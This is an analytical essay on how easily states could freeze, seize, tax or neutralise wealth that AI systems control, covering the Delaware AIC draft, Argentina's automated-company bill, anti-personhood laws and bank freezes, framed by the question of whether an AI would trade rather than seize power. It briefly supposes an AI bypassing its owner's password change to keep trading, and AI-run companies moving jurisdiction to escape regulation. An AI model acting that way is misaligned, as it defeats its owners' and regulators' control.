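# Which forms of AI-held wealth states could most easily reverse

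## What it means for an AI to hold wealth and for a state to reverse it

AI-held wealth consists of assets whose use an AI system decides, regardless of who legally owns them. These can include bank deposits, shares, computing hardware, cryptocurrency and intellectual property. Customers' dependence on an AI's service can work much like an asset, because people who cannot do without the service keep paying for it. A state can reverse any of these forms of wealth. A reversal is any state action that ends the AI's use of the wealth, either by taking it or by making it useless. Courts, tax offices and police forces have long experience of doing this to people and companies but almost none of doing it to AI systems, so most of the evidence comes by analogy.

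In the dispute over how dangerous AI systems with unusual goals would be, some writers argue that such an AI would do better to earn and trade than to seize power. An AI that cared only about proving theorems, for example, could sell its labor, spend the wages on computing time, and avoid the risk of a failed coup. This argument assumes that the AI could keep what it earned. If a government could empty the AI's accounts at will, the AI would gain much less from lawful work and have less reason to prefer it. How much less depends on the form of the wealth, since a state can reach some assets within hours and others hardly at all.

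### Three senses of "AI-held"

The plainest way for an AI to hold an asset would be to have legal title in its own name, meaning ownership that a court will recognize and enforce. An AI with title to a house could sell it or sue a stranger who moved in. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes owning property, making contracts and going to court in one's own name. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, adds the right to open a bank account. States can grant most of these rights one at a time. Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?*, names only one fixed requirement of legal personhood, the capacity to sue and be sued, and regards the rest as open to choice. That requirement makes sense for property, because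 an owner who cannot go to court has to rely on others to respect the ownership.

No country currently appears to let an AI system hold legal title to property. The Law Commission's paper assumes that AI has no legal personality, and Brakel describes AI systems as currently counting as tools. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) describes the long-standing scheme behind this, in which law separates objects from persons, and natural persons from "fictional" ones such as corporations. AI systems are classed as objects, and an object cannot own another object. There were two apparent exceptions in 2017, when Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia and Tokyo's Shibuya district gave "residency" to an AI system, but *AI and the Law* notes that some commentators took both announcements for publicity.

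The possibility that some jurisdiction lets an AI own assets itself cannot be ruled out, but current proposals suggest otherwise. Legal experts quoted in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* expected Argentina to be the first country to legislate even for companies run by AI. Under Argentina's bill, the company, not the program, would have the rights and the assets, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

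A company can therefore supply what the AI lacks, because it has title, can sue, and may act on whatever an AI system decides. A person can do the same. For example, a retired dentist who moves her savings wherever an AI tells her to has title to wealth that the AI directs. Wealth can already be "AI-held" in this second sense, in some form, but how much control the AI has depends on the arrangement that puts its decisions into effect. A company's directors can overrule the system, and the dentist can stop following its instructions.

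The third sense is practical control without legal title. An AI that knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can send the coins without an owner's cooperation, whether or not the law regards the AI as more than software. But this control gives the AI no legal standing to complain if someone else takes the coins.

An AI can control wealth without holding title to it. Suppose a software company opens a brokerage account in its own name and gives its AI system the login. The AI picks shares, places orders and doubles the money within a year, but it has no title to any of it. The broker's only client is the company, and if the company goes bankrupt, its creditors can claim the whole account, including the gains from the AI's trades. Scherer made this distinction a decade ago, when he observed that electronic systems already execute financial transactions and that owning the underlying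 assets would be a different matter.

Whether the AI directs the developer's assets depends on its permissions. If it may trade but not withdraw, it decides which shares the developer owns and little else. If it may also spend the gains on computing time of its own choosing, the account is AI-held wealth in a fuller sense, for as long as the developer allows it. If an employee must approve every order and actually examines each one, the employee decides and the AI only advises. The AI has practical control only while its login works, and the developer can end that control by changing the password. An AI that got around the new password and kept trading would have practical control against the owner's will, but it would fall outside the lawful case with which the argument for earning and trading began.

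Identifying the holder is also difficult in a way that has no close parallel among human owners. Brakel notes that a developer can copy an AI system into thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight. If a thousand copies trade from one account, it is unclear whether there is one holder or a thousand. It is also unclear whether the wealth changes hands when the developer replaces the system with a newer model. The Law Commission's paper observes that AI systems with separate personality would need some means of identification, comparable to a person's name, birth date and national insurance number. For wealth without title, a simpler but slightly crude practical answer is that the holder is whichever system makes the decisions at the time.

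### The kinds of reversal

States have six broad ways to end someone's use of an asset. These differ in who holds title afterwards and in whether the state acquires anything.

| Measure | What the state does | Title afterwards | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Forbids the owner to move or use the asset | The owner | A bank blocks a customer's account on a court's order. The balance still belongs to the customer, but the card stops working. |
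| Seizure | Takes possession of the asset | The owner, until a court rules otherwise | Police tow away a car that they believe burglars used. |
| Forfeiture | Transfers title to itself by legal process, usually because of a link to crime | The state | A court awards the state a flat that a fraudster bought with victims' money. |
| Nationalization | Takes ownership of a company or industry by law, with or without compensation | The state | A parliament makes the state the owner of a private railway and pays the shareholders a fixed sum. |
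| Confiscatory taxation | Taxes the asset so heavily that keeping it no longer pays | The owner, in name | A yearly tax on a holiday cottage exceeds any rent that the cottage could earn. |
| Neutralization | Destroys the asset's usefulness to the holder without acquiring it | The owner | A city cancels a taxi driver's license. The cab stays in the garage and earns nothing. |

Freezes and seizures usually stop an asset from disappearing while officials decide whether to go further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, builds its rules around this sequence. *Interpretative Note to Special Recommendation III* (2019), which concerns terrorist funds, requires countries to be able to freeze assets without delay on reasonable grounds. Confiscation, FATF's word for what the table calls forfeiture, needs an order or mechanism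 from a competent authority or a court. A state can therefore freeze an AI's assets before the case for confiscation is fully argued, and the freeze may do most of the damage if the AI needs to pay this month's computing bill.

These standards concern the proceeds and tools of crime, so they are limited evidence about how states could treat an AI that has broken no law. That limit is not strict, because even before FATF tightened its standards in 2023, it asked countries to consider confiscation without a criminal conviction, or rules that make an offender demonstrate the lawful origin of property. Even so, a law-abiding AI is less exposed to forfeiture than to nationalization, heavy taxation or neutralization, none of which requires wrongdoing. A legislature could also expose such an AI to forfeiture by making it an offense for an AI to control assets at all.

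Taxation gradually becomes confiscation as the rate rises. A $100 holding that earns $5 a year still grows under a yearly tax of 2 percent of its value. A tax of 6 percent takes more than the holding earns, so the holder must sell a little each year to pay it. At 25 percent, the holding shrinks to about $49 in three years without any official seizing it.

Neutralization usually hurts the owner, but with AI-held wealth the state can leave the owner alone and cut only the link between the owner and the AI. This option hardly exists for anyone other than AI systems. A rule that a human being must direct every brokerage account would leave the developer in the earlier example as rich as before, but would end the AI's wealth as soon as it took effect. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a state Senate bill that would declare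 that AI cannot own property or serve as a manager or director of a company. The ban on ownership would rule out title in the AI's own name. The ban on managing would cover much of the wealth that an AI directs through a company, though a human director who simply followed the AI's advice might technically comply.

A state can also act on the AI instead of the asset, by ordering whoever runs the AI's machines to switch it off. The AI could then no longer use any of its holdings. Because a shutdown affects every kind of holding, it does little to help rank them by how easily a state could reverse them. It matters to the comparison mainly where people depend on the AI's services, since a shutdown would hurt them too.

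### Five measures for comparing holdings

Bank deposits, patents and data centers have little in common, so comparing them requires measures that apply to all of them. One such measure is the number of control points. A control point is a person, firm or machine that a state can use to reverse a holding without help from any other. In the brokerage example, the broker is a control point because it can block the account, as are the developer, who can change the password, and the firm hosting the AI, which can cut off the machines. Because the state needs only one of them, more control points make a holding easier to reverse. If the state must instead persuade several parties to act together, none of them is a control point, and the holding is harder to reverse.

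The time a reversal takes has a legal part and a practical part. The legal part lasts until an official has authority to act, which takes perhaps a day for an urgent freeze and months or years for an act of parliament that nationalizes an industry. The practical part runs from then until the AI can no longer use the asset. FATF (2025), in its guidance on asset recovery, lists steps that include identifying, tracing and valuing the property, freezing or seizing it, confiscating it, enforcing the order, and managing and disposing of the property. Cases can stall at any of these steps. FATF introduced its stronger toolkit because countries were recovering only a small percentage of criminal proceeds worldwide, despite wide legal powers. States could probably act faster against lawful AI-held wealth than that record suggests, because criminals try to hide what they own, while a company that files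 honest accounts helps the authorities find its assets.

How much AI-held wealth a state can reverse alone depends partly on where the assets are. A government can give binding orders to a bank on its own territory but can only ask or press a bank abroad. If an AI's assets are all in one country, one government can make the decision alone, whereas reaching assets in several countries may require treaties, parallel court cases and a lot of time. A state's reach also depends on which firms it has authority over, because a state with no authority over a foreign warehouse may have plenty over the company that supplies it.

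The fourth measure is what the state gets from the action. Sometimes it gains the value. FATF reports that income from a confiscated apartment in London now funds an orphanage in Mongolia that serves more than 300 children. In the United States, the state passed the value on to other people through a fund built from confiscated assets, which helped more than 40,000 victims recover 91 percent of their losses. Sometimes the state only denies the value to the holder, as when the city cancels the taxi license and nobody acquires a cab. The prospect of gain adds a motive. A government short of money may find reasons to take a full bank account that it would never find to disable a patent. Denying the AI its wealth can be motive enough for a government that fears what the AI would do with it.

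The last consideration is the cost to the state and the harm to third parties. The state pays for officials and court time, and perhaps for compensation. It may also lose investment if other owners conclude that their property may be next. The state may or may not care about the harm to third parties. Creditors go unpaid, fellow shareholders lose value, and customers lose a service. Employees can be harmed too, for example when a freeze on a company's account stops the cleaners' wages along with the AI's spending.

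By nearly all of these measures, the brokerage account is easy for a state to reverse. It has at least three control points, and a freeze could take effect within hours. If the broker and the developer are in one country, that country can reach the whole balance without another state's help, and forfeiture would give it the money. The developer would bear most of the loss. It might object strongly and hire good lawyers, but it would be defending its own property.

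### Ease of reversal and insecurity

A holding is easy to reverse if a state can end the AI's use of it with little time, effort or outside help. It is insecure if an AI that obeys the law still runs a substantial risk of losing that use. Ease concerns what the state is able to do, which depends mostly on control points, time and reach. Insecurity also depends on whether the state has reason to act, and so largely on what it would gain and lose by acting.

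A simple inequality shows how the two connect. Let *g* be the benefit that a government sees in reversing a holding, in money or in safety. Let *a* be the effort of acting, and *c* the harm to others that the government counts as its own problem. A government that weighs these things has reason to act when

*g* > *a* + *c*

An easily reversed holding has a low *a*, but it may still be safe if *c* is high. Suppose that an AI-run company schedules operations for a country's hospitals and keeps its earnings in a local bank. A judge could freeze the account in an afternoon, so *a* is perhaps $100,000 worth of official time. The government would like the AI to have less money and values that result at $10 million. But the company would then stop paying for its computers and the scheduling would fail. The government puts the harm to patients at $50 million, so it leaves the account alone. Real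 governments do not calculate this neatly, and one that is frightened or badly informed may act anyway. The inequality does not include that risk.

In the opposite case, a holding is hard to seize but easy to make useless. A state may have no means of obtaining the secret key to an AI's cryptocurrency wallet. But if it forbids every shop, exchange and cloud provider in its territory to accept coins from the AI, the AI can't spend them there. A state could also leave the money alone and ban the AI from using the resources it wants the money for. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that an AI with goals of its own would need money, computing power or other resources to pursue them, and raises the possibility that a judge might bar a lawbreaking AI from computing power. An AI under such an order could have a large bank balance and be unable to spend it on anything it wanted.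 A holding is therefore only as hard to reverse as the easiest effective measure against it is to carry out, and a test that considered only seizure would miss some holdings that are easy to reverse in other ways.

Ease of reversal also has legitimate uses. *AI and the Law* lists, among the objections to legal personality for AI, the complexity of letting an AI hold funds that people it harms can claim against. A court can collect damages only from assets it can reach. If the state may take an AI's bank deposit only after the AI has broken a law or failed to pay a debt, the AI can keep the money by behaving well, so the deposit is easy to reverse but not insecure. The same deposit becomes insecure if the government may take it regardless of what the AI has done.

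The balance can also shift with no change to the asset. If the hospitals in the example train their own staff to do the scheduling, the harm from a freeze might fall from $50 million to $2 million. The government's $10 million benefit would then exceed the cost of acting. The account would still be at the same bank and under the same law, and a judge would still need an afternoon to freeze it, but the AI could no longer count on keeping the money.

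## Laws that give or deny an AI the power to own

Bank deposits, patents and shares are claims that banks, registries and courts have to honor only for holders the law recognizes. If the law stops recognizing an AI as a holder, its bank no longer has a client, the owner named in the registry no longer legally exists, and no court will hear the AI's complaint. The state therefore does not have to find each account or contest each patent. Spreading wealth across banks and industries, which protects an investor against most misfortunes, does not protect against the loss of legal recognition.

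Assets an AI controls in practice, such as cryptocurrency whose private key it knows, last a little longer. A rented server also keeps running until somebody shuts it down, but an AI without legal status cannot enforce its contract with the cloud company.

A status law, which grants or denies AI systems or the companies they run the power to own and contract, can determine both how easily the holder ceases to exist and who then gets its wealth. In England, anything a company still owns when it ceases to exist passes to the Crown. Other laws give what is left to the company's former owners.

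### Companies with nobody in them

No country appears to let an AI hold title in its own name, so the legal status that matters at present is that of companies. How far company law can help an AI own things depends on whether a company needs to have any humans in it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that a company in the United States may not. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners ("members") are not liable for its debts and can set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement.

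A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement requires the company to follow an algorithm's decisions and to continue after its last member leaves. The person puts money into the company and resigns. The company, now without members, can still own property, make contracts and sue, with the algorithm making its decisions.

The main obstacle is a rule that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The rule is in the uniform act on which a number of states modeled their LLC statutes. Bayern treated it as a default that the operating agreement could override, since the act did not list it among the rules that members may not change. He also described a fallback in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so neither is ever without one.

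In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. He expected such companies to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. He also doubted that governments could stop them. American authorities often do not know who controls the companies they register. A company that dislikes a new rule can convert itself into a company of another state, and states that compete for registration fees have reason to welcome it. If LoPucki is right, withdrawing legal status is less effective than it looks, because an AI-run company could leave before the law took effect. But moving its registration, which can take only a few days, would not move its data center.

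Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, which legislators wrote on the assumption that an LLC has members. A judge who agreed with Scherer could find that the company had dissolved 90 days after its member resigned, perhaps years before the case began. Every contract the company had made since then would be in doubt.

The law still seems unsettled on whether an AI agent can run a company without human managers. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite a 2023 essay in *Science* that said several states have no law that clearly forbids it. John Nay, who co-wrote that essay, runs Norm Ai, a company that builds AI for legal work, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They propose a new kind of company to resolve the uncertainty.

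### The Delaware draft

Delaware matters here because so many American businesses register there. The June 2 text of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, and all AICs would operate inside a supervised trial program, or "regulatory sandbox". John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the legislation, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*.

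An AIC cannot use either of Bayern's routes. It must have exactly one member, it dissolves if it has none, and the operating agreement may not change that. One AIC may not be the member of another. The member must be a living human or one of several kinds of Delaware business, and the sandbox admits only businesses. An ordinary Delaware LLC qualifies, so if Bayern is right about ordinary LLCs, one with no members might in theory become the member of an AIC. The officials who admit applicants would probably notice, since every application must name an individual as the point of contact.

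Under the draft, the company owns the assets, the member owns the company, and the AI agent only manages the company. WHYY goes further than the draft when it describes the agent as having a type of legal personhood and being able to own assets. The member receives the profits, may alter the agent's abilities and training, and may dissolve the company at any time. The agent may decide to pay out money before dissolution, but only to the member.

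Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. Under the draft, however, only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. If a supplier cheated the company, or an official took its money unlawfully, the agent could only ask the member to object.

Suppose an AIC translates contracts and has saved $2 million. The agent may spend the money on computing time, advertising or human translators, so this is AI-held wealth in a fairly full sense. But the member, a software corporation, can close the company whenever it chooses. Once the company has paid its debts, whatever is left of the $2 million belongs to the corporation.

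The agent also depends on the member's finances. If the member loses a lawsuit and does not pay, a court may order the sale of its interest in the AIC. If the member goes bankrupt, it automatically stops being a member, and the AIC dissolves because it has no members left. A well-run and profitable AIC could therefore close because of a bad investment elsewhere in the member's business.

The draft's rules on capital protect the AIC's creditors but also give the state another means of control. An AIC must be able to carry on its business and pay its bills, and it must always have total assets greater than its debts plus a minimum amount, and cash at least equal to that minimum. The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State. Suppose an AIC has $300,000 in cash, no other assets and $100,000 in debts. It passes if the minimum is $150,000, since it then needs more than $250,000 in assets,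 but if the Secretary sets the minimum at $250,000, it needs more than $350,000 and fails. The member would have to add over $50,000, and if it refused, the Secretary could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, to dissolve the company.

Under these rules, the draft may also shield owners from liability less than critics commonly claim. The member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member, but it must add capital as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors may enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty would require the member to contribute enough to cover a large judgment against the AIC, which is hard to reconcile with the limit on its liability. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

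### How Delaware could end an AIC

To enter the sandbox, an applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent at the end of the trial, or sooner if officials withdraw permission. It must also describe the emergency measures it could use to promptly stop any unauthorized activity by the agent. The means of reversal are therefore in place before the company earns any money.

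The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chooses, administers the sandbox. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the administrator may immediately suspend or revoke a member's participation and order the AIC dissolved. The administrator needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken certain rules, is breaking them or is about to. The violations include crimes and deceptive trade, but also conduct "otherwise contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State", so an AIC could be dissolved even if it had obeyed every law.

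The member may appeal to the sandbox committee, which has ten voting members. The Secretary of State chairs the committee and appoints two of those members. The member cannot appeal the committee's decision to a court. A court might still hear a claim that officials had violated the Constitution, but it would not hear an ordinary claim that they had misjudged the facts.

A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General may also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company. Sufficient grounds include too little capital, unlawful activity, business outside the company's stated purpose, and 30 days without an AI agent. The judge may choose a milder remedy. When Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list the program's protections, they include this route but leave out the administrator's power to order dissolution directly, which is faster and easier to use.

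An AIC can lose part of its status over a small debt. If it does not pay the $1,000 it owes the state each year, it cannot bring or continue a case in any Delaware court until it does, and the Attorney General may seek an order on five days' notice that stops it from doing business. After three unpaid years, the Secretary must cancel the company.

When an AIC dissolves, its money goes first to creditors, among whom the state has priority for the annual tax, and then to the member. Dissolution is a neutralization in this comparison, because the AI loses the use of everything while the state acquires almost nothing. A government would therefore have little reason to close an AIC to raise money, but one worried about the agent would find it easy to do. This is partly because the member loses the business but keeps the money left after creditors are paid, and so has less reason to resist than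 the developer whose brokerage account a state froze.

The AIC's status would also end without any decision against it. The draft gives these companies perpetual duration, subject to other Delaware law, but the sandbox lasts 30 months, each test must finish within 24 months, and the whole act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The program can lapse without a vote, although creating it takes three-fifths of the members of each house because the bill imposes a tax and fees.

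The legislature could also repeal the act early, and the draft makes any repeal binding on existing AICs. Delaware's statutes for ordinary corporations and LLCs contain similar clauses. Legislatures began reserving this power in advance after *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which the US Supreme Court treated a corporate charter as a contract that a state could not rewrite at will. Ordinary companies are protected because repealing their statutes would disrupt a vast number of businesses, whereas repealing the AIC act would disrupt a few companies in a trial whose customers already knew it was temporary. An AI that directs an ordinary company through a cooperative owner may therefore be safer than one managing an AIC, although its position is less official.

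### Pressure from Congress

The draft has no sponsor or bill number, and Delaware's legislative session ended on July 1, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) reported. Lawmakers are expected to take it up when they return in January 2027, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. No AIC exists yet, so the draft doesn't affect anyone's current holdings.

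In late October 2026, James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer to request all of the administration's documents on the policy's development by November 9 (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). Comer was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer noted that the letter came days before an election and said the state would wait "till the political winds die down".

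TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Comer also warned of possible federal legislation. This may be the most important part of the dispute for AI-held wealth, because LoPucki's escape route depends on having another state to move to, and an act of Congress could close it nationwide. Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's House, told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law was what could kill the state's registration business. Delaware earns so much from registering ordinary companies that it might well give up AICs to protect that income.

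Burns also sees the AIC's liability shield as a way to bring in more money, which is roughly the competition for fees that LoPucki predicted. TechRadar reports that the investor Mark Cuban had urged governors to let anyone incorporate with an AI agent because "First to market makes a killing". LoPucki also expected this competition to make regulation virtually impossible. Delaware's first attempt fits that prediction less well, because it gives officials more power over AICs than they have over ordinary companies.

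### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a bill that would allow for AI-run companies within the existing forms of company. It would replace a company law in force since 1972. Article 14 covers any company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the liability clause, which would make the automated company liable with its own assets for harm its algorithms or agents cause to others. The company would also have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

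Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators that an automated company is a subtype of the ordinary stock corporation and keeps all of its duties and restrictions, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). If that is right, withdrawing the status would do less damage than in Delaware. If a later Congress repealed article 14, the company could appoint human managers and continue as a stock corporation, keeping its property and avoiding liquidation. The AI would lose its position, but it might keep some influence if the managers continued to follow its advice.

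President Javier Milei defended the plan against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has long warned that companies could give AI systems a way to own property and gain influence as legal persons. Milei replied that legal status makes such companies easier to fine, seize or dissolve. In *Milei vs. Harari*, a La Nación newspaper article on the dispute, Tomeo (2026) warned against letting innovation become an excuse to weaken principles that had worked for decades.

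Milei's reply has a good deal to support it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make the same case for Delaware, arguing that legal form creates a defined target for responsibility and damages. They add that a ban would push AI commerce offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. According to La Nación's *Senado*, Matías Álvarez, who heads Argentina's financial intelligence unit, told senators that the reform would give the authorities direct access to monitor and trace companies. The bill would also recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on programmed rules recorded on a blockchain, but only if they agree to identify all their ultimate owners. An AI that works through a registered company gains access to the courts, and in exchange the state learns where to find the company's owners and assets.

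The power to dissolve a company answers only part of Harari's worry, because the company can grow rich and influential first, and a state may hesitate to dissolve one on which many people have come to depend. Fines and seizures also can take only what the company has. Suppose an automated company with $50,000 in assets causes $400,000 of damage. Under the original article 14, the victims could recover at most $50,000 from the company, even if it had paid its shareholders a million dollars the year before. They might have claims against other people under general law, but article 14 offers none. Ricardo Nissen, who twice headed the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, told the Senate that the reform's main purpose was to keep businessmen from having to answer for anything.

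The objection had some effect. In August 2026 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that the bill would require an identifiable party to take responsibility for each automated company. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* described this as a complete reversal of the bill's original spirit. Bullrich left it unclear whether the responsible party must be a human being. She spoke of physical persons, but also of putting at least one legal person, which can be another company, on the management body. Either version would give the state another means of control, since it could fine or give orders to the responsible party without acting on the AI itself.

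More than 30 organizations still wanted article 14 removed when C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported their letter, and the promised changes had not yet appeared. The bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation committee when the government called Congress into extraordinary session for December 2026. Grupo La Provincia's *Extraordinarias* (2026) lists the 11 subjects Congress may take up in that session, and the company-law reform is not among them. Unless the government adds it, the bill must wait until 2027. According to El Destape's *Milei abre las extraordinarias en el Congreso que definirá su 2027*, everything with Sturzenegger's signature had been shelved after an earlier defeat over land law, although one of his other bills has since returned to the list.

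A different bill, the Súper RIGI, is on the December list and has passed the lower house. It would offer tax, customs and currency benefits to large investments in new industries. An AI-run company might benefit if the bill became law, but it would not create automated companies or make Argentina recognize them.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have instead moved to deny AI personhood. Idaho declared in 2022 that artificial intelligence shall not be granted personhood in the state. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in an AI, a body of water, a plant or an animal. A bill in Oklahoma would also deny AI personhood.

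These measures have almost no effect on existing holdings. No AI in Idaho held title to property in 2022, so none could lose it. A company that follows an AI's every instruction is still a legal person, so a ban on AI personhood does not affect its bank account. The measures would matter if another jurisdiction allowed an AI to hold title in its own name. Suppose such an AI lent money to a restaurant in Salt Lake City that did not repay it. Utah's law would prevent a court there from recognizing the AI as a lender with a right to sue. If a company managed by the AI had made the loan, the company could still sue.

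Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is much broader and would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property, including financial accounts and intellectual property. It would also bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Assets that an AI generates or manages would legally belong to the people or organizations responsible for it. The Missouri bill that would ban AI ownership and management is similar.

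A law against AI controlling assets would leave owners' title intact but end the AI's control, as would a rule that a human must direct every brokerage account. How many accounts it would reach depends on how courts read "controlling". Banks and investment funds already let software place orders without human approval, so a literal reading would disrupt a good deal of ordinary finance. If a court instead counted an asset as under human control whenever a person could intervene, most of today's AI-directed accounts would remain lawful. This narrower reading is more likely because it would avoid that disruption, unless the legislature exempts ordinary trading software and aims the ban at AI agents with wider powers.

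Ohio could not easily use such a law to dismiss the manager of a Delaware AIC that did business in Ohio, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about who may run it. Ohio might still refuse to let the company register to do business there, or forbid Ohio banks to take orders from the agent. The AIC would keep its title in Delaware, but its money in an Ohio bank would stay there until the member or another human told the bank to move it.

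## Bank accounts and securities

An AI that directs a company's money will probably keep it in a bank and with a broker, as other companies do. Both are control points because the company can use its money and shares only through them.

A deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer. When a company deposits $1 million, the bank owns the money and the company gets a right to repayment on demand. To pay a supplier, the company asks its bank to reduce this debt and send the same amount to the supplier's bank. The payment can't happen unless the bank acts on the request, so a government can stop it just by forbidding the bank to act.

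Most investors in listed securities also depend on a firm's records. In the United States, a central depository is the registered owner of most listed shares. It records how many it holds for each broker, and each broker records how many it holds for each customer. A customer's creditor generally has to serve a court order on that customer's own broker, since only the broker's records show what the customer has. The main difference from a deposit is that customers' shares stay separate from the broker's own assets if the broker fails, while depositors become creditors of a failed bank.

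### How freezes and forfeitures proceed

American sanctions law provides one of the fastest ways to freeze an account. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then publishes the names of the people and companies it is sanctioning. It doesn't warn them first, because they could move their money.

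Banks and brokers compare OFAC's sanctions list with their customers' names, birth dates, addresses and registration numbers. A firm that finds a match must block the account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. It must also block the accounts of any company in which listed persons together own at least half, even if the company itself isn't listed. The owner then needs a license to use the money or sell any shares in the account, even if the shares are losing value.

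The owner can ask OFAC to remove its name from the list or sue in federal court, where judges usually defer to the government on national security. The government has no deadline for releasing the money or proving a crime, and it has kept some Cuban assets blocked since 1963. But the law covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so it largely wouldn't apply to a company that an AI runs for American owners unless Congress changed it.

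The government could use civil forfeiture against such a company if it could link the money to a crime. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property itself, which is why cases have names like *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. Investigators first get a warrant to seize the balance by showing a judge probable cause. The agency then normally has 60 days to notify anyone with an interest in the money. If the owner files a claim, the government has 90 days to sue or return the money. In court, it must show that a link to crime is more likely than not, but it does not need to convict anyone. If nobody files a claim, the agency can usually keep property worth up to $500,000 without suing.

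Britain's account freezing order involves a court earlier. Police can ask a magistrates' court to freeze an account containing at least £1,000 if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or is intended for use in crime. The court can hear the request without telling the account holder, and the freeze can ordinarily last up to two years. During the freeze, a senior officer may issue a forfeiture notice, which gives the holder at least 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the state gets the money without a further hearing. A British freeze therefore has an end date, unlike one imposed by OFAC, but the owner may wait much longer for a decision than in an American forfeiture case. In both countries, an owner who doesn't respond can lose the money by default, and an AI without legal standing cannot respond for the owner.

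### The human behind the account

The FATF's international standards against money laundering require a bank to identify the people behind each account. When the customer is a company, the bank must look for the people who ultimately own a controlling share, often defined as 25 percent. If it finds none, it must look for people who control the company in some other way, and if that also fails, it must identify whoever holds the senior managing position. The standards assume that this person is human, so a company with an AI manager and no identifiable human owner would fail at the last step. A bank that cannot complete these checks should refuse to open an account, or close an existing one.

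An AI with a cooperative human can pass the checks, but its access then depends on that person. Suppose the retired dentist who follows an AI's investment advice gives it her login and then dies. Once her bank learns of the death, it stops accepting instructions through the login, and the money goes to her heirs. If a company's only director resigns, the bank will ask who the new director is and may refuse payments until it gets an answer. If nobody tells the bank about the death or resignation, the account may stay open for some time. American states take custody of abandoned accounts, typically after three to five years without contact from the owner. It is unclear whether an AI's logins would count as contact from the owner.

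A bank can also act without any order from the state. Canadian finance officials told Parliament that banks may freeze accounts in normal circumstances when they suspect fraud or theft, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures*. Canadian law also forbids a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer's transactions as suspicious, so the customer may never learn why the bank became wary. Some countries limit banks' freedom to turn people away. Canadian banks must open basic deposit accounts for consumers, subject to exceptions, according to a written government answer on openparliament.ca, but neither an AI nor the company it runs is a consumer.

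When a bank closes the account of a company run by an AI, it still owes the company the balance. The AI loses the use of the money only until another bank accepts the company. But if every bank decides that companies run by AI are too risky, the effect is close to a freeze, and the company has no government decision to challenge in court.

### Canada's account freezes of February 2022

In early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions and the government occupied central Ottawa with trucks and blocked border crossings. The government invoked the Emergencies Act on February 14, for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. An economic order that took effect the next day required banks, credit unions, payment firms and other financial companies to stop serving anyone who took part in the prohibited protests, directly or indirectly. The firms did not need a court order, and customers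 could not sue a firm that had complied in good faith.

The police gave financial firms information on 57 people and organizations. The firms searched their records for matches and also had to look for participants themselves. Isabelle Jacques, a senior finance official, told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency (2022) that the government had frozen nothing, because the banks made the final decision. This is narrowly true, but the banks were obeying a legal duty. The Canadian Bankers Association conceded to the Commons committee that banks would have found it very hard to dispute information from the police.

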